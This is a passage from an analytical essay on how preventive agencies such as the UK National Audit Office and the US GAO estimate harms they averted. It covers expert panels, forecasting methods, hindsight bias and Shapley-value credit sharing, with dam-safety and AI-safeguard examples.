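These percentages are answers to the fifth interview question in numerical form. They are public and simple, and they stop the NAO from taking full credit for a reform that was already half done. But they leave out when the department would have acted without the audit. Suppose a department saves £100 million a year for five years after an audit, and the NAO claims 50%, or £250 million. The audit was worth £100 million if the department would otherwise have acted one year later, and £400 million if it would have waited four years.

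The 50% rate also mixes up how unsure the NAO is that it made a difference with how large a difference it made. The NAO is unsure because the department "may" have intended to act. More evidence could settle whether the NAO made a difference and move the claim to 100% or zero.

The published list of benefits doesn't show which rate the NAO applied to each. In one case, the NAO says that the body that buys supplies for English hospitals used its recommendations to "add momentum" to existing work, which sounds like the 25% rate. The NAO puts its own contribution in that case at £106 million.

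Other claims depend on several decisions. The NAO warned that a contractor working on a new radio network for the emergency services had a possible conflict of interest, because it also supplied the old one. The Home Office then wrote to the competition regulator, which reviewed the market and eventually capped the contractor's charges. The NAO claimed £113 million in savings from this in 2025. An evaluator would interview whoever decided to write the Home Office's letter, and then someone at the regulator who knew whether it would have reviewed the market anyway.

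### Pricing fraud that did not happen

The second-largest claim for 2025 is for fraud and error that the government avoided when it helped people pay their energy bills. Average household bills more than tripled between summer 2021 and the start of 2023, and the government responded with eight support schemes. The NAO had reported on heavy losses from hurried Covid-19 support for businesses, and in early 2021 it had published guidance on how to avoid repeating them. The government used this work when it ran the energy schemes.

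The energy department estimated that 0.7% of the energy payments were fraudulent or mistaken, compared with 4.6% of the Covid-19 business grants. The National Audit Office estimated what the losses would have been at a rate similar to the Covid-19 schemes', and valued its own impact at £443 million.

That baseline is generous to the NAO, which concedes that precise like-for-like comparisons are impossible. Much of the energy support reached households as a discount that suppliers took off their bills, which leaves less room for false claims than a cash grant to a business. Officials who had just seen Covid-19 money lost to fraud also had their own reasons to be careful. The NAO could allow for some of this by claiming only 50% or 25% of the savings, but readers can't tell whether it did. If it used the gap between 4.6% and 0.7%, £443 million is all the fraud avoided on about £11 billion of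 payments, half of it on £23 billion, or a quarter of it on £45 billion.

The largest claim for 2024 was also for a loss that never occurred. The National Audit Office's *Annual Report and Accounts 2024-25* (2025) credits the office with £1,372 million because the Treasury improved its control of contingent liabilities (promises to pay if something goes wrong) and the government avoided projects with unacceptable risks. This claim and savings on Covid-19 testing contracts made up almost half of the £5,273 million claimed for the year.

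Totals therefore vary widely from year to year. The National Audit Office's *Estimate memorandum for 2025-26* (2025) gives £1,588 million for 2023, less than a third of the 2024 figure. The NAO counts a benefit in the year it is identified, even if it built up over several earlier years, so a high total may reflect much earlier audits.

### Who decides what

The audited body confirms that a benefit occurred and that the data and calculations are reasonable. A panel of senior NAO staff decides whether the NAO caused the benefit and what share to claim. A non-executive member of the NAO's board checks that the panel is working as intended. The accountancy firm Crowe, which audits the NAO, reviews the whole statement to check that the NAO has applied its own principles properly, but it does not set the shares.

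The National Audit Office (NAO) used to count a benefit only once the department had agreed that the NAO's recommendations had produced it, according to *The impact of our value for money work*. Crowe's *National Audit Office Value for Money Review* (2020) found that this led the NAO and departments to negotiate over claims. In many cases a department could say that it had started to act before the audit, which left the NAO with nothing to claim. Crowe concluded that the NAO was under-reporting its impact and suggested replacing agreement with a published method that outsiders could audit.

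The new rule first applied to the 2024 figures. The transcript of the Public Accounts Commission's *NAO Annual Report 2024-25 and Supplementary Estimate 2025-26* (2025) records Geoffrey Clifton-Brown, an MP, asking whether the NAO had "watered down" its method, since its claimed return had risen from £17 to £53 for every £1 spent. Gareth Davies, who heads the NAO, said it had not. He said the external auditors had questioned whether an auditor should negotiate credit with a body it audits, and that the return would still have been £40 under the old rule.

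Nearly all of the difference between £40 and £53 seems to come from two 2024 items, worth £1,226 million together, that the Treasury rejected. Removing them lowers the return to about £41.

### The Treasury's objection

The same two items appear in the 2025 list, where they are worth about £635 million, or 24% of the total. One is a cut in the lifetime limit on a tax relief for people who sell their businesses (£464 million), and the other is a cut in the rates of a research relief for small and medium-sized firms (£171 million). According to a note in the National Audit Office (NAO) statement, the NAO and Parliament's Committee of Public Accounts had worked on tax reliefs for several years and recommended that the Treasury and the tax authority evaluate how effective the reliefs were. The NAO says this informed the decision to change the reliefs, and that the savings resulted "in part" from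 its work. The same note includes the reply from the Treasury and the tax authority that the savings came from a policy change Parliament had made by law.

The Treasury's reply is a weak argument about cause. Parliament voted on what ministers proposed, and the question is why ministers proposed it. Similarly, a dam inspectorate can deserve credit for a repair that only the owner could order.

The NAO's own case has a gap, though, because it had recommended evaluating the reliefs, and ministers went further and cut them, perhaps for political reasons or to raise money. At a hearing recorded by the UK Parliament, the Committee of Public Accounts also complained that the government did not always evaluate its reliefs, a subject the committee had already examined in 2015 and 2018. The committee relies heavily on the NAO's reports, so the NAO was partly responsible for that pressure, but the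 committee's members also had views of their own.

Evidence that could settle the dispute probably exists. Treasury officials who prepared the cuts could say when they first considered them and who raised the idea, and their drafts and advice to ministers would have dates. Neither side has published any such evidence, so readers have to choose between the accounts of two interested parties.

Without the disputed items, the NAO's 2025 return falls from £24 to about £18 for every £1, which is still above its £15 target. Cutting a tax relief mostly moves money from taxpayers to the government, so the government's saving is largely a loss to taxpayers. An estimate of the harm the NAO prevented should therefore leave such items out, even if the NAO caused all of the savings.

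### America's accomplishment reports

The US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal spending for Congress, claims a far larger sum, $62.7 billion in financial benefits for the 2025 fiscal year (GAO, 2026). The largest item it lists is $16.6 billion from stronger fraud controls in a pandemic loan programme, which is again money that was not lost.

GAO staff document each claim in an "accomplishment report". *GAO Had a Reasonable Basis for Reporting Its Largest Financial Benefits* (2010), by GAO's Office of the Inspector General, lists the conditions. An agency or Congress must have completed or substantially completed the action, generally within the past two fiscal years. The staff must show a causal link between GAO's work and the action. They may claim only the benefit beyond what the agency was already doing, and only for a number of years set by the type of benefit.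 GAO prefers estimates from outsiders, such as the affected agency or the Congressional Budget Office, and makes its own when there are none.

Unlike the Treasury, GAO has no difficulty counting savings that come through legislation, and its benefits include changes in tax law. Its conditions, as the inspector general lists them, do not include fixed shares like the NAO's 50% and 25%. Its baseline is also a poor estimate of what would have happened without GAO, because an agency that was already planning to change would not have carried on as before.

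Each claim passes through several hands. A director reviews it, a colleague who did not work on the audit checks every fact and figure, and the head of the team approves it. GAO's chief quality officer must also approve any claim of $100 million or more. For the 2009 fiscal year, GAO's management asked its inspector general to audit the ten claims of $1 billion or more, after all those people had signed them. Six of the ten changed:

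| What the inspector general's staff queried | Change to the claim |
|---|---|
| Whether the agency's restructuring of a programme was final | −$1,150 million (postponed to the next year) |
| Savings that had begun in 2008, not 2009 | −$729 million |
| Savings that had begun much earlier, and a baseline that the team had not subtracted | +$1,190 million |
| Overlap with two claims from the year before | −$466 million |
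| Thin documentation | −$106 million |
| A rounded-up figure | −$0.3 million |

The total fell about 5%, from $26.21 billion to $24.95 billion. This net change understates the errors in some of the claims, because one large increase offset much of the reduction. Adding up the changes regardless of direction gives $3.64 billion, or 14% of the original total.

None of the six changes came from a finding that GAO had not caused the action or that the agency would have acted anyway. The inspector general's staff compared the paperwork with GAO's rules and concentrated on the rules that affect the amount. Their audit is good evidence that the sums were roughly right by those rules, but much weaker evidence of what agencies would have done without GAO.

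### Which way the answers lean

Officials give an agency too much credit out of courtesy, particularly when the question is vague. In the National Audit Office's latest survey, 75% of senior officials agreed that it had influenced better financial management in their organisation. Departments accepted, at least in part, 96% of the 1,716 recommendations it made in the six years to March 2025, and have implemented 69%. Officials can easily agree with an auditor in general terms, and none of these figures measures how many of the changes departments would have made unprompted.

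People who depend on an agency's goodwill have a stronger reason to give it generous credit. A dam owner expects another inspection, and an AI developer that praises a safety institute's tests may want early warning of flaws next time. The agency can also depend on the people it asks. An auditor who needs a department's agreement before claiming a saving has a reason to be lenient with that department, which is presumably why the NAO's auditors disliked the old arrangement.

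An agency gets less credit when decision-makers are reluctant to admit they needed its help. An owner who says it would have left the spillway alone until 2031 is admitting that it would have left 40,000 people in danger, and its lawyers would much prefer it to say that it was already dealing with the problem. Departments gave the NAO similar answers. Crowe did not establish how many of those answers were false, and some departments surely had started to act before the auditors arrived.

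Faulty memory can lead decision-makers to give an agency too little credit or too much. After the repair, a director may sincerely feel that it was bound to happen, or may remember a dramatic report and forget two years of quiet warnings from the company's own engineers. The problem grows with time, as people change jobs. GAO's two-year limit helps, but the NAO sometimes counts benefits that are several years old.

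Evaluators should not assume that these biases cancel out. Which one is stronger probably depends on who will hear the answer. A manager may politely give a friendly inspector credit in conversation but refuse to sign a public statement that the company would have done nothing. Evaluators should therefore promise confidentiality and give more weight to answers that go against the speaker's interest, such as an owner's admission that it had no plans to repair the spillway.

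### Safeguards with evidence behind them

Having someone else redo the calculation has the best record. GAO's ten largest claims had already passed every internal check, and new auditors still made $3.64 billion in changes. Consulting specialists also helps. In the one case where a GAO team had consulted GAO's own economists before final approval, its claim fell by $964 million. GAO has required that consultation for claims of $500 million or more since 2010.

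Asking for documents also has some support, since the claim with thin documentation fell by about 8% once the team had obtained more.

Removing departments' veto raised the NAO's total for 2024 by about a third, so the total depends on who decides what the NAO caused. The new figure isn't necessarily more accurate, because departments had a motive to deny the NAO credit and the NAO has a motive to claim it. A panel independent of both would be a better judge, ideally one that read the interviews and dated documents before seeing how much money was at stake.

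The evidence for blinding comes mostly from other fields. In medical trials, assessors who know which patients received the treatment tend to report larger benefits than assessors who don't. It is reasonable to expect a similar bias from interviewers who know which agency is paying them, though the comparison is imperfect because company directors may guess which agency is involved. Pollsters have repeatedly found that earlier questions can change the answers to later ones. Naming the agency late in the interview takes no extra work, so there is little reason not to do it.

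A further safeguard is to ask decision-makers about their plans before the agency has told them anything. Crowe recommended that the NAO consider the likely impact of each audit at the outset, and the NAO agreed to look at settling its share of the credit earlier. A dam inspectorate could go further and request the owner's five-year programme of works on the first day of an inspection. The owner could not yet know what the report would say, so gratitude and hindsight could not affect the answer. An owner who wants to look diligent might still list repairs it would never pay for, so the inspectorate should ask for the budget the board has approved.

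## Asking experts what would have happened

Evaluators turn to outside experts when the decision-maker won't answer or has a strong reason to distort the truth, and when the question is about the harm itself rather than the decision. A dam owner's directors, for example, may refuse to say what they would have done without the inspectorate's report, or leave the answer to a lawyer. Even a frank director can't tell an evaluator whether the old spillway would have failed, or how many of the 40,000 people below it would have died.

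Outside experts are a poor substitute for good records, though. An engineer from another company knows how owners usually behave but not what this board had planned. If the owner has an approved five-year budget, evaluators should read it before paying a panel to guess the owner's plans.

### Running a panel

Whether there would have been a disaster without the inspectorate is too large a question for anyone to answer well, so the organiser splits it up. Insurers and retired dam executives can estimate how likely the owner would have been to rebuild the spillway just as soon without the report. Engineers can estimate the yearly chance of failure with the old spillway and with the new one, and flood modellers can estimate how much damage a failure would do. The organiser then enters their estimates into the formula for risk reduction.

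Careless wording can reverse the answer. *Reciprocal Scoring* (Karger, Monrad and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of asking how many Americans would die of Covid-19 if the government did or did not require masks. A forecaster who is sure that masks save lives might still predict more deaths with a mandate, because governments are most likely to impose one when many people are dying. Karger and colleagues instead told forecasters to assume that the policy began immediately and that nothing else changed. The dam panel should likewise picture this same dam in March 2026 with the report never sent, not a safer dam that never needed a report.

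The organiser then gives every expert the same file, with the best arguments on both sides, and asks for estimates in private so that nobody follows the most senior person. A common procedure is the IDEA protocol (Investigate, Discuss, Estimate, Aggregate). *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025) describes the four numbers each expert supplies for each question: the lowest plausible value, the highest plausible value, a best guess, and their confidence that the truth lies between the two limits. Letting experts choose their own limits and then rate their confidence is meant to reduce overconfidence.

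Next, the experts discuss their answers. *Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation* (2025) explains that the aim is to clear up ambiguous wording and share evidence, not to reach agreement. One expert may have counted a concrete patch as a repair while another had a full rebuild in mind. Someone may know that the owner's insurer had been cancelling policies that spring. Each expert then gives a second private estimate, which can be the same as the first, and the organiser combines these second estimates.

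Asking experts is slow. The cybersecurity study needed 50 sets of estimates from each expert for a single model of ransomware attacks on small firms, and the process took weeks or months. Some researchers have tried replacing the panel with language models. *Scalable Delphi* (2026) cites an earlier attempt in which the models' ratings of scenarios correlated only moderately with people's and skewed positive.

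### Extinctions that did not happen

Conservationists have used the IDEA protocol to ask almost exactly the question a preventive agency faces. In *How many bird and mammal extinctions has recent conservation action prevented?*, Bolam, Mair and colleagues (2021) identified 39 bird and 21 mammal species that conservation might plausibly have saved since 1993. They asked 28 evaluators for birds and 26 for mammals to suppose that all conservation action had stopped in 1993, and to estimate the chance that each species would have died out in the wild by 2020. Each evaluator gave a lowest plausible, highest plausible and best estimate. The evaluators then discussed the species on conference calls and revised their estimates in private.

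The median best estimate was at least 90% for 15 of the birds and above 50% for another 11. Adding six species that survived only in captivity at some point in the period, Bolam and colleagues concluded that conservation had prevented 21 to 32 bird extinctions, along with 7 to 16 mammal extinctions. Ten bird and five mammal species did die out, or probably did, so without conservation there would have been roughly three to four times as many extinctions.

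The question is usefully specific, and reporting a range with two thresholds is more honest than reporting a single total. But all the evaluators co-wrote the paper, and many worked for conservation organisations. The file on each species also summarised the key arguments that it would have died out without help, which encourages high estimates unless the case for survival gets equal space. Chance also affected the results slightly, since each group held two calls with largely different people, and using only the second call would have moved five species across the 50% threshold.

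Other choices lowered the estimate. For example, Bolam and colleagues assigned zero probability that conservation had prevented the extinction of any species they excluded, including those that were declining fast but still had more than 250 adults. The finding that conservation prevented a few dozen extinctions looks sound, but it can't be used to credit a particular zoo or ministry, because the baseline assumes that nobody did any conservation work.

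### Whose estimate should count for more

The three best-known procedures differ mainly in how the experts interact and how the organiser combines their answers:

| Procedure | What the experts do | Usual way of combining answers |
|---|---|---|
| Delphi | Answer anonymously over several rounds, seeing the group's answers and reasons between rounds | Equal weights |
| IDEA | Answer privately, discuss, then answer privately again | Equal weights |
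| Classical model | Answer test questions with known answers as well as the real ones | Weights based on the test |

IDEA is a modified form of Delphi. Another method, the classical model developed by the mathematician Roger Cooke, tests experts on questions with known answers before using their estimates. For example, a dam engineer might have to estimate how many of 200 spillways built in the 1960s needed major repairs within 50 years, and give a range that should contain the true number 90% of the time. Over ten such questions, about nine of the engineer's ranges should contain the right answer. The model gives more weight to experts whose ranges meet this standard and are also narrow, because a range of 0 to 200 would always be right but wouldn't be informative.

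The weights can change an agency's credit a great deal. Suppose three experts put the chance that the owner would have repaired the spillway anyway at 90%, 50% and 20%. With equal weights, the average is 53%. If the experts instead get weights of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 based on their answers to the test questions, the average is 0.6 × 90% + 0.3 × 50% + 0.1 × 20%, or 71%. The inspectorate's expected share of the repair's benefit then falls from 47% to 29%. For a repair worth £100 million a year, that reduces the inspectorate's credit from £47 million to £29 million a year.

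That share is an average. The report deserves full credit if the owner would otherwise have waited, and none if the owner would have acted anyway. Multiplying the share by £100 million assumes that, without the report, the owner would have been no more likely to act on a dangerous spillway than on a harmless one. If owners notice dangerous spillways sooner, the £29 million is too high.

If the same experts had received the weights in the opposite order, the average would have been 36% and the inspectorate's share 64%. Whoever writes the test questions therefore has a lot of influence, so the agency should not write them.

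There is good evidence that experts need checking. *Expert Elicitation* reports that in 33 applications of the classical model between 2006 and 2015, fewer than a third of the individual experts were statistically accurate. Whether weighting experts by performance fixes this is more disputed. Colson and Cooke, in *Cross validation for the classical model of structured expert judgment*, found that performance weights beat equal weights in 32 of the same 33 studies, but that comparison favours performance weights because it used the same questions to set and judge them. When Colson and Cooke set the weights on 80% of the questions and judged them on the rest, performance weights won in 26 of the 33 studies on an index that rewards both accuracy and narrow ranges, but did worse than equal weights on accuracy alone.

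In *The reliability of aggregated probability judgments obtained through Cooke's classical model*, Lin and Cheng (2009) left out one question at a time and set the experts' weights using the rest. They found that performance weighting no longer clearly beat equal weighting. Both methods did better than relying on the single best expert.

Much of the gain may come simply from asking experts for ranges. Cooke, Marti and Mazzuchi (2019) found that combining experts' full ranges improved predictions over a plain average of their middle estimates, by 29% with equal weights and by 58% with performance weights.

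Performance weighting probably helps when there are enough good test questions, but writing them takes time. An organiser can also combine procedures, and Hemming shows how to run an IDEA panel and then apply the classical model's weights. When there are only three experts and their answers are as far apart as 90%, 50% and 20%, the evaluator should publish the results under both sets of weights.

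### When no answer ever arrives

The main objection to expert panels on prevented harm is that nobody can score an expert on a counterfactual, so an expert who is careless or biased faces no consequences. A weather forecaster who gives a 70% chance of rain learns the next day whether it rained, but nobody will ever learn whether the owner would have rebuilt the spillway without the report.

One answer is to score experts on related questions whose answers become known. In 2025 the nonprofit Active Site ran a randomised trial of whether large language models help novices with laboratory work relevant to making a virus. The trial gave 153 people eight weeks to complete three core tasks, some with the internet alone and some with language models as well. Parry, Williams and colleagues, in *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, collected forecasts of the results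 before they were known. The forecasters included 17 virologists, 30 biosecurity experts and 30 "superforecasters", people with a record of accurate predictions.

| | Completed all tasks, internet only | Completed all tasks, with language models |
|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters' median forecast | 8% | 16% |
| Virologists' median forecast | 30% | 40% |
| Actual result | 6.6% | 5.2% |

The virologists knew the most about laboratories but made the least accurate forecasts, although with only 17 of them the gap could be partly due to chance. An evaluator who had weighted the panel by reputation would have favoured the less accurate forecasters.

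Weighting by accuracy would have made less difference to the estimate that matters, the chance of a human-caused outbreak in 2028 that killed at least 100,000 people or did $1 trillion of damage. The median was 0.3% for the whole panel and 0.18% for the 15 people who had forecast the trial best. Accurate forecasts about novices doing lab work are only weak evidence of good judgement about epidemics. It would be better to test experts on cases closer to the ones they have to judge. The dam panel could study anonymised files on owners who had a weak spillway and received no report, predict what each owner did, and then learn the answer.

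### Predicting the other panel

Reciprocal scoring gives experts a reason to work hard on a question whose answer will never be known. The organiser splits skilled forecasters into two teams that can't communicate and pays each person according to how close their forecast comes to the other team's median. If everyone expects the other team to research the question honestly, the best strategy is to do the same.

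Karger and colleagues tested this on 1,284 people recruited online, who forecast ten quantities, such as oil prices and Covid-19 cases, a few weeks ahead. They randomly split people into three groups. They told the first group that prizes would go to whoever came closest to the true answers, the second that prizes would go to whoever came closest to a panel of superforecasters, and the third that winners would be drawn by lot. Median scores, where lower is better, were −0.53 for the first group, −0.52 for the second and −0.34 for the third. Predicting the superforecasters therefore worked about as well as predicting the truth, though slightly less well on a second measure that also counted the ranges people gave.

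Lehmann (2024), in *Mechanisms for belief elicitation without ground truth*, points out that this was not quite a test of reciprocal scoring, because the participants were predicting the answers of a separate panel of known experts rather than a team of people like themselves, and may have treated the panel as a stand-in for the truth. Lehmann reviewed more than 25 schemes for rewarding honest answers to unverifiable questions, and found the evidence for them too sparse and weak to recommend any of them yet.

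In the summer of 2020, Karger and colleagues also used the method on real counterfactuals. Two teams of about a dozen accurate forecasters estimated American Covid-19 deaths under 13 possible policies. The teams ranked the policies very similarly, with a correlation of 0.83. Their combined estimate was that a federal mask mandate would prevent about 30,000 deaths in 2020.

The teams agreed with each other, but their forecasts of deaths were too low. Their median forecast for 2020 without any new policy was 280,000, and the actual number was just under 379,000. For 2021 they forecast about 110,000, and 317,000 people had died by late September. They also ranked a three-week stay-at-home order as the most effective single policy, while several later studies found only weak evidence for such orders. The order in the question was stricter than most real ones, which may explain part of the difference.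 Teams that read the same newspapers and models can easily make the same mistake.

Reciprocal scoring also penalizes people for using knowledge that others lack. A former employee who remembers the board refusing money for the spillway should say that the owner would have waited. But if the other team has never heard of that meeting, she will score higher by ignoring it. Large teams help because someone on the other team is more likely to know, but few people know what happened in one company's boardroom. The method works much better for questions about public evidence, such as how often spillways of a certain design fail, than for questions about a single owner's intentions.

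People who predict others' answers well may just hold typical opinions. *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) describes a large tournament on existential risk in which the superforecasters who best predicted other people's answers put the chance of human extinction by 2100 at 0.4%, compared with 7% among those who predicted them worst. The first group may understand the arguments better, but it is also easier to guess opinions you share.

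### Hindsight and favourite theories

People who know how something turned out tend to think it was always likely. In 1975 the psychologist Baruch Fischhoff gave students a passage about the war of 1814 between the British and the Gurkhas of Nepal, and asked how likely each possible ending was. Students who did not know the ending put the chance of a British victory at 34% on average, while those told that the British had won put it at 57%. Students told that the Gurkhas had won put the chance of that ending at 38%, compared with 21% among those who did not know. In a further experiment he asked people to answer as if they did not know the ending, and they still gave higher estimates for the ending they had been told.

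This bias mostly lowers the credit a preventive agency gets. Outside experts, as well as the owner's directors, may feel afterwards that the repair was bound to happen. Once the inspectorate has published the fault, it may also seem too obvious for the owner's engineers to have missed.

The best protection is to record forecasts before anyone knows what the agency has found. At the start of the year, a panel could estimate the chance that each of 100 owners will begin a major spillway repair within two years if no inspector visits. The inspectorate would then visit 20 of them, chosen at random. The evaluator could compare the forecasts for the other 80 with what those owners did, and correct any lean towards optimism before using the forecasts for the 20. The weakness is that the panel doesn't know about the particular crack an inspector will find, which might have been so visible that any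 owner would have acted.

Recording forecasts early does not stop experts from letting their theories determine their answers. In work published in 1998, Philip Tetlock, a psychologist who co-invented reciprocal scoring, asked specialists in world politics how plausible it was that well-known events could have gone differently. Those with strong theories and a preference for tidy explanations tended to dismiss claims that something else had almost happened if those claims threatened their theories. But when their own forecasts failed, they readily argued that the predicted event had almost happened.

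An engineer who believes in regulation will probably say that the owner would have left the spillway unrepaired, while one who believes in markets will probably say that the insurer would have stepped in. The organiser should recruit both and ask them, before they open the file, how often they think inspectors change what owners do. If their general opinions predict their answers about this dam almost perfectly, they learned little from the file, and the panel's average mostly reflects who was invited.

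Tetlock and Richard Ned Lebow found a different fault in 2001, when they asked experts about the Cuban missile crisis. Experts who considered violent endings in detail, one kind at a time, judged violence more likely overall than experts who considered it as a single possibility. The first group's probabilities for peace and for violence could add up to more than 100%. So a panel that lists five ways the owner might have repaired the spillway anyway, and no ways it might have put the work off, will probably give the inspectorate too little credit. The organiser should list ways of both kinds and make the probabilities add up to 100%.

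### Panels on AI safeguards

Researchers have recently begun to ask experts how much a safeguard would change the risks from AI, and the answers depend heavily on how the safeguard is described. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) reports a three-round Delphi study of 272 experts, run in late 2025. The experts estimated the chance that each of 24 kinds of risk would cause a catastrophe by 2030, such as more than a million deaths or $100 billion in losses. They first assumed that nobody adds any AI-specific protections, then that governments and organisations make "pragmatic and cost-effective efforts". The average estimate fell from 21% to 12% for AI-enabled weapons and cyberattacks, and from about 17% to 7% for competitive races between developers.

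Nobody can credit these reductions to a specific policy, because the experts were not told what the policy was. Saeri and colleagues kept the description short to avoid anchoring people on numbers such as a share of GDP, and they acknowledge that different experts may have imagined different measures. They also warn that people who volunteer for such surveys may be more worried than most experts, and that specialists tend to give extreme outcomes higher probabilities than superforecasters do.

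The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards* surveyed 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 skilled forecasters about the risk in 2028 of a human-caused epidemic that kills more than 100,000 people, and about how specific safeguards would change that risk. The experts' median estimate was 0.3%. It rose to 1.25% if AI had enabled half of non-experts to make influenza virus. It fell to 0.4% if, in addition, developers kept their models proprietary and guarded them against jailbreaks (attempts to talk a model out of its safety rules), and the law required DNA-synthesis companies to screen their customers and orders.

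By these figures, the AI companies' safeguards and the screening law would together remove 0.85 of the 0.95 percentage points that AI had added. This is the difference between two medians, not the typical expert's own estimate of the effect, and the survey does not separate the effects of the two measures. The experts also underestimated what AI could already do. Most expected that AI would not match a top team of virologists on a troubleshooting test until after 2030, but OpenAI's o3 model had done so by April 2025.

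An agency that wanted credit for such safeguards would also need an estimate of the chance that they would not have existed without the agency. If a panel put that chance at 20%, the agency would have lowered the yearly risk by 0.17 percentage points, preventing at least 170 expected deaths a year. This assumes that half of non-experts can make influenza with AI's help. If the panel gave that assumption a one-in-ten chance of being true, and the safeguards did nothing otherwise, the agency would have prevented at least 17 expected deaths a year.

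## Dividing credit among several actors

An agency may calculate that its work on AI safeguards prevented 17 expected deaths a year. The companies that guarded their models and the legislature that passed the screening law can do the same calculation for themselves. If all three were necessary, each can truthfully claim to have prevented all 17 deaths, and a newspaper that adds up the claims will count the same deaths three times and report 51.

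The opposite happens when actors can replace one another. Each of the two dam inspectors would have spotted the same fault, so neither visit earned any credit. Philosophers call this overdetermination. Sempere (2019), in *Shapley values*, an essay on how donors should measure their impact, points out that by this reckoning neither Newton nor Leibniz had any impact by inventing calculus, because both invented it at roughly the same time.

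The philosopher Parfit (1984) illustrates both problems in "Five Mistakes in Moral Mathematics", a chapter of *Reasons and Persons*. Floodwater has trapped a hundred miners, and the weight of four people on a platform will raise the lift that saves the miners. If only four people can come, each can say that all hundred miners would have died without his or her help. If a fifth person joins them on the platform, none of the five can say that even one miner would have died without his or her help, because the other four would have been enough.

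An actor's marginal credit is the difference between what happened and what would have happened without that actor, assuming all the others acted as they did. It is not a share of the result, and the marginal credits of several actors can add up to far more or far less than they achieved together.

Epidemiologists face this problem when a disease has several causes. For each risk factor, they calculate an attributable fraction, which is the proportion of cases that would not occur without it. These fractions can add up to more than 100% even if each is correct. If a man got cancer only because he both smoked and drank, giving up either habit would have prevented it, so his case counts towards both fractions. Lee and Wu (2023), in *Disease Attribution to Multiple Exposures Using Aggregate Data*, add up the published fractions for deaths from oesophageal cancer: 39.1% for smoking, 31.8% for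 alcohol, 19.0% for a diet low in fruit, 18.6% for high body weight and 7.3% for chewing tobacco, a total of 115.8%. The fractions for ischaemic heart disease in the European Union total 269%, according to Plass, Hilderink and colleagues (2022), in *Estimating risk factor attributable burden*.

Lee and Wu also show how large the overlap can be. Among men in Taiwan, they attribute 18.5% of deaths from oral cancer to chewing betel quid alone, 19.7% to smoking alone and 27.1% to the combination. Ending betel chewing would prevent 45.6% of the deaths, and ending smoking would prevent 46.8%. If one campaign ended chewing and another ended smoking, crediting each with its full effect would add up to 92.4% of the deaths, but together they would have prevented only 65.3%.

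### Three searches for the same flaw

Suppose a new AI model has a dangerous flaw. The developer's own testing team has a 60% chance of catching it before release, an AI safety institute has a 50% chance, and a group of outside researchers has a 30% chance. They work independently, and a report from any one of them will get the flaw fixed. The chance that all three miss it is 0.4 × 0.5 × 0.7, or 14%, so there is an 86% chance that at least one catches it.

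With 100 such flaws, the average result would be:

| Who catches the flaw | Number of flaws |
|---|---|
| Team only | 21 |
| Institute only | 14 |
| Researchers only | 6 |
| Team and institute | 21 |
| Team and researchers | 9 |
| Institute and researchers | 6 |
| All three | 9 |
| Nobody | 14 |

If each group claims every flaw it caught, the team claims 60, the institute 50 and the researchers 30, which makes 140 claims for 86 flaws. If each group claims only the flaws that the other two missed, the claims are 21, 14 and 6, which makes 41. Nobody then gets credit for the other 45 flaws, each of which at least two groups caught. For a single flaw, the marginal credits are 0.21 for the team, 0.14 for the institute and 0.06 for the researchers.

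The institute's 0.14 depends on the groups searching independently. If they use similar methods, they will tend to find the same flaws. If the team finds everything the institute finds, the institute still catches 50 flaws but its marginal credit is zero.

### The Shapley value

One way to get credits that add up is to imagine the groups joining one at a time and credit each with what it adds. If the team joins first, then the institute, then the researchers, their credits are 0.60, 0.20 and 0.06, which add up to 0.86. But the institute would get 0.50 if it joined first. NHTSA's division of lives saved among car safety features depends on the order in the same way.

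The Shapley value deals with this by averaging over every possible order. Lloyd Shapley proposed it in his 1953 doctoral dissertation, and Serrano (2007), in *Cooperative Games*, writes that economists usually treat it as a rule for how people ought to be paid, not a prediction of how they will be. With three groups there are six orders:

| Order of joining | Chance of a catch before the institute joins | Chance after it joins | Institute adds |
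|---|---|---|---|
| Institute, team, researchers | 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Institute, researchers, team | 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Team, institute, researchers | 0.60 | 0.80 | 0.20 |
| Researchers, institute, team | 0.30 | 0.65 | 0.35 |
| Team, researchers, institute | 0.72 | 0.86 | 0.14 |
| Researchers, team, institute | 0.72 | 0.86 | 0.14 |

The last column adds up to 1.83, and dividing by six gives the institute a Shapley value of 0.305. The same calculation gives the team 0.39 and the researchers 0.165, and the three values add up to 0.86.

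The general formula, as the Encyclopedia of Mathematics' *Shapley value* gives it, is

φᵢ = Σ [(|S| − 1)! (n − |S|)! / n!] × [v(S) − v(S without i)]

Here φᵢ is actor i's Shapley value, n is the number of actors, and v(S) is what a group S achieves by itself. The sum runs over every group S that includes actor i, and |S| is the number of actors in S. The fraction with factorials is the proportion of orders in which the other members of S join first and i joins next. For the institute, the formula gives ⅓ × 0.50 + ⅙ × 0.20 + ⅙ × 0.35 + ⅓ × 0.14, which is again 0.305.

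Shapley proved that his rule, the Shapley value, is the only one with all four of these properties: the credits add up to the total, actors who contribute equally get equal credit, an actor who adds nothing to any group gets nothing, and an actor's credit for two separate results together is the sum of its credits for each.

The last property makes the calculation much easier, because an evaluator can divide the credit one flaw at a time. Any one group is enough to catch a flaw, so the groups that caught it split the credit equally. The institute gets full credit for the 14 flaws that only it caught, half credit for the 27 that it and one other group caught, and a third for the 9 that all three groups caught. Its total credit is 14 + 13.5 + 3, or 30.5 flaws per 100.

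### Degree of responsibility

The computer scientists Chockler and Halpern have proposed another measure, which does not divide the total. In *Responsibility and Blame*, they define a cause's degree of responsibility for a result as 1/(k + 1), where k is the smallest number of other things that would have to change before the result depended on that cause. Anything that was not a cause gets zero.

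In their main example, a candidate wins an election by 11 votes to 0. Five other voters would have to switch before any one vote became decisive, so k is 5 and each voter has a responsibility of 1/6. If the candidate wins 6–5, every vote for the winner is already decisive, so k is 0 and each of those six voters has a responsibility of 1.

If the team and the institute both catch a flaw, the institute's responsibility is 1/2, because the result would depend on the institute only if the team missed the flaw. It is 1/3 if all three groups catch the flaw and 1 if only the institute does. The average over 100 flaws, counting zero for those the institute misses, is 0.305, the same as the Shapley value. The two measures agree here only because any one finder is enough. In the 6–5 election, the voters' responsibilities add up to 6, so publishing them as shares would credit the voters with six victories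 instead of one.

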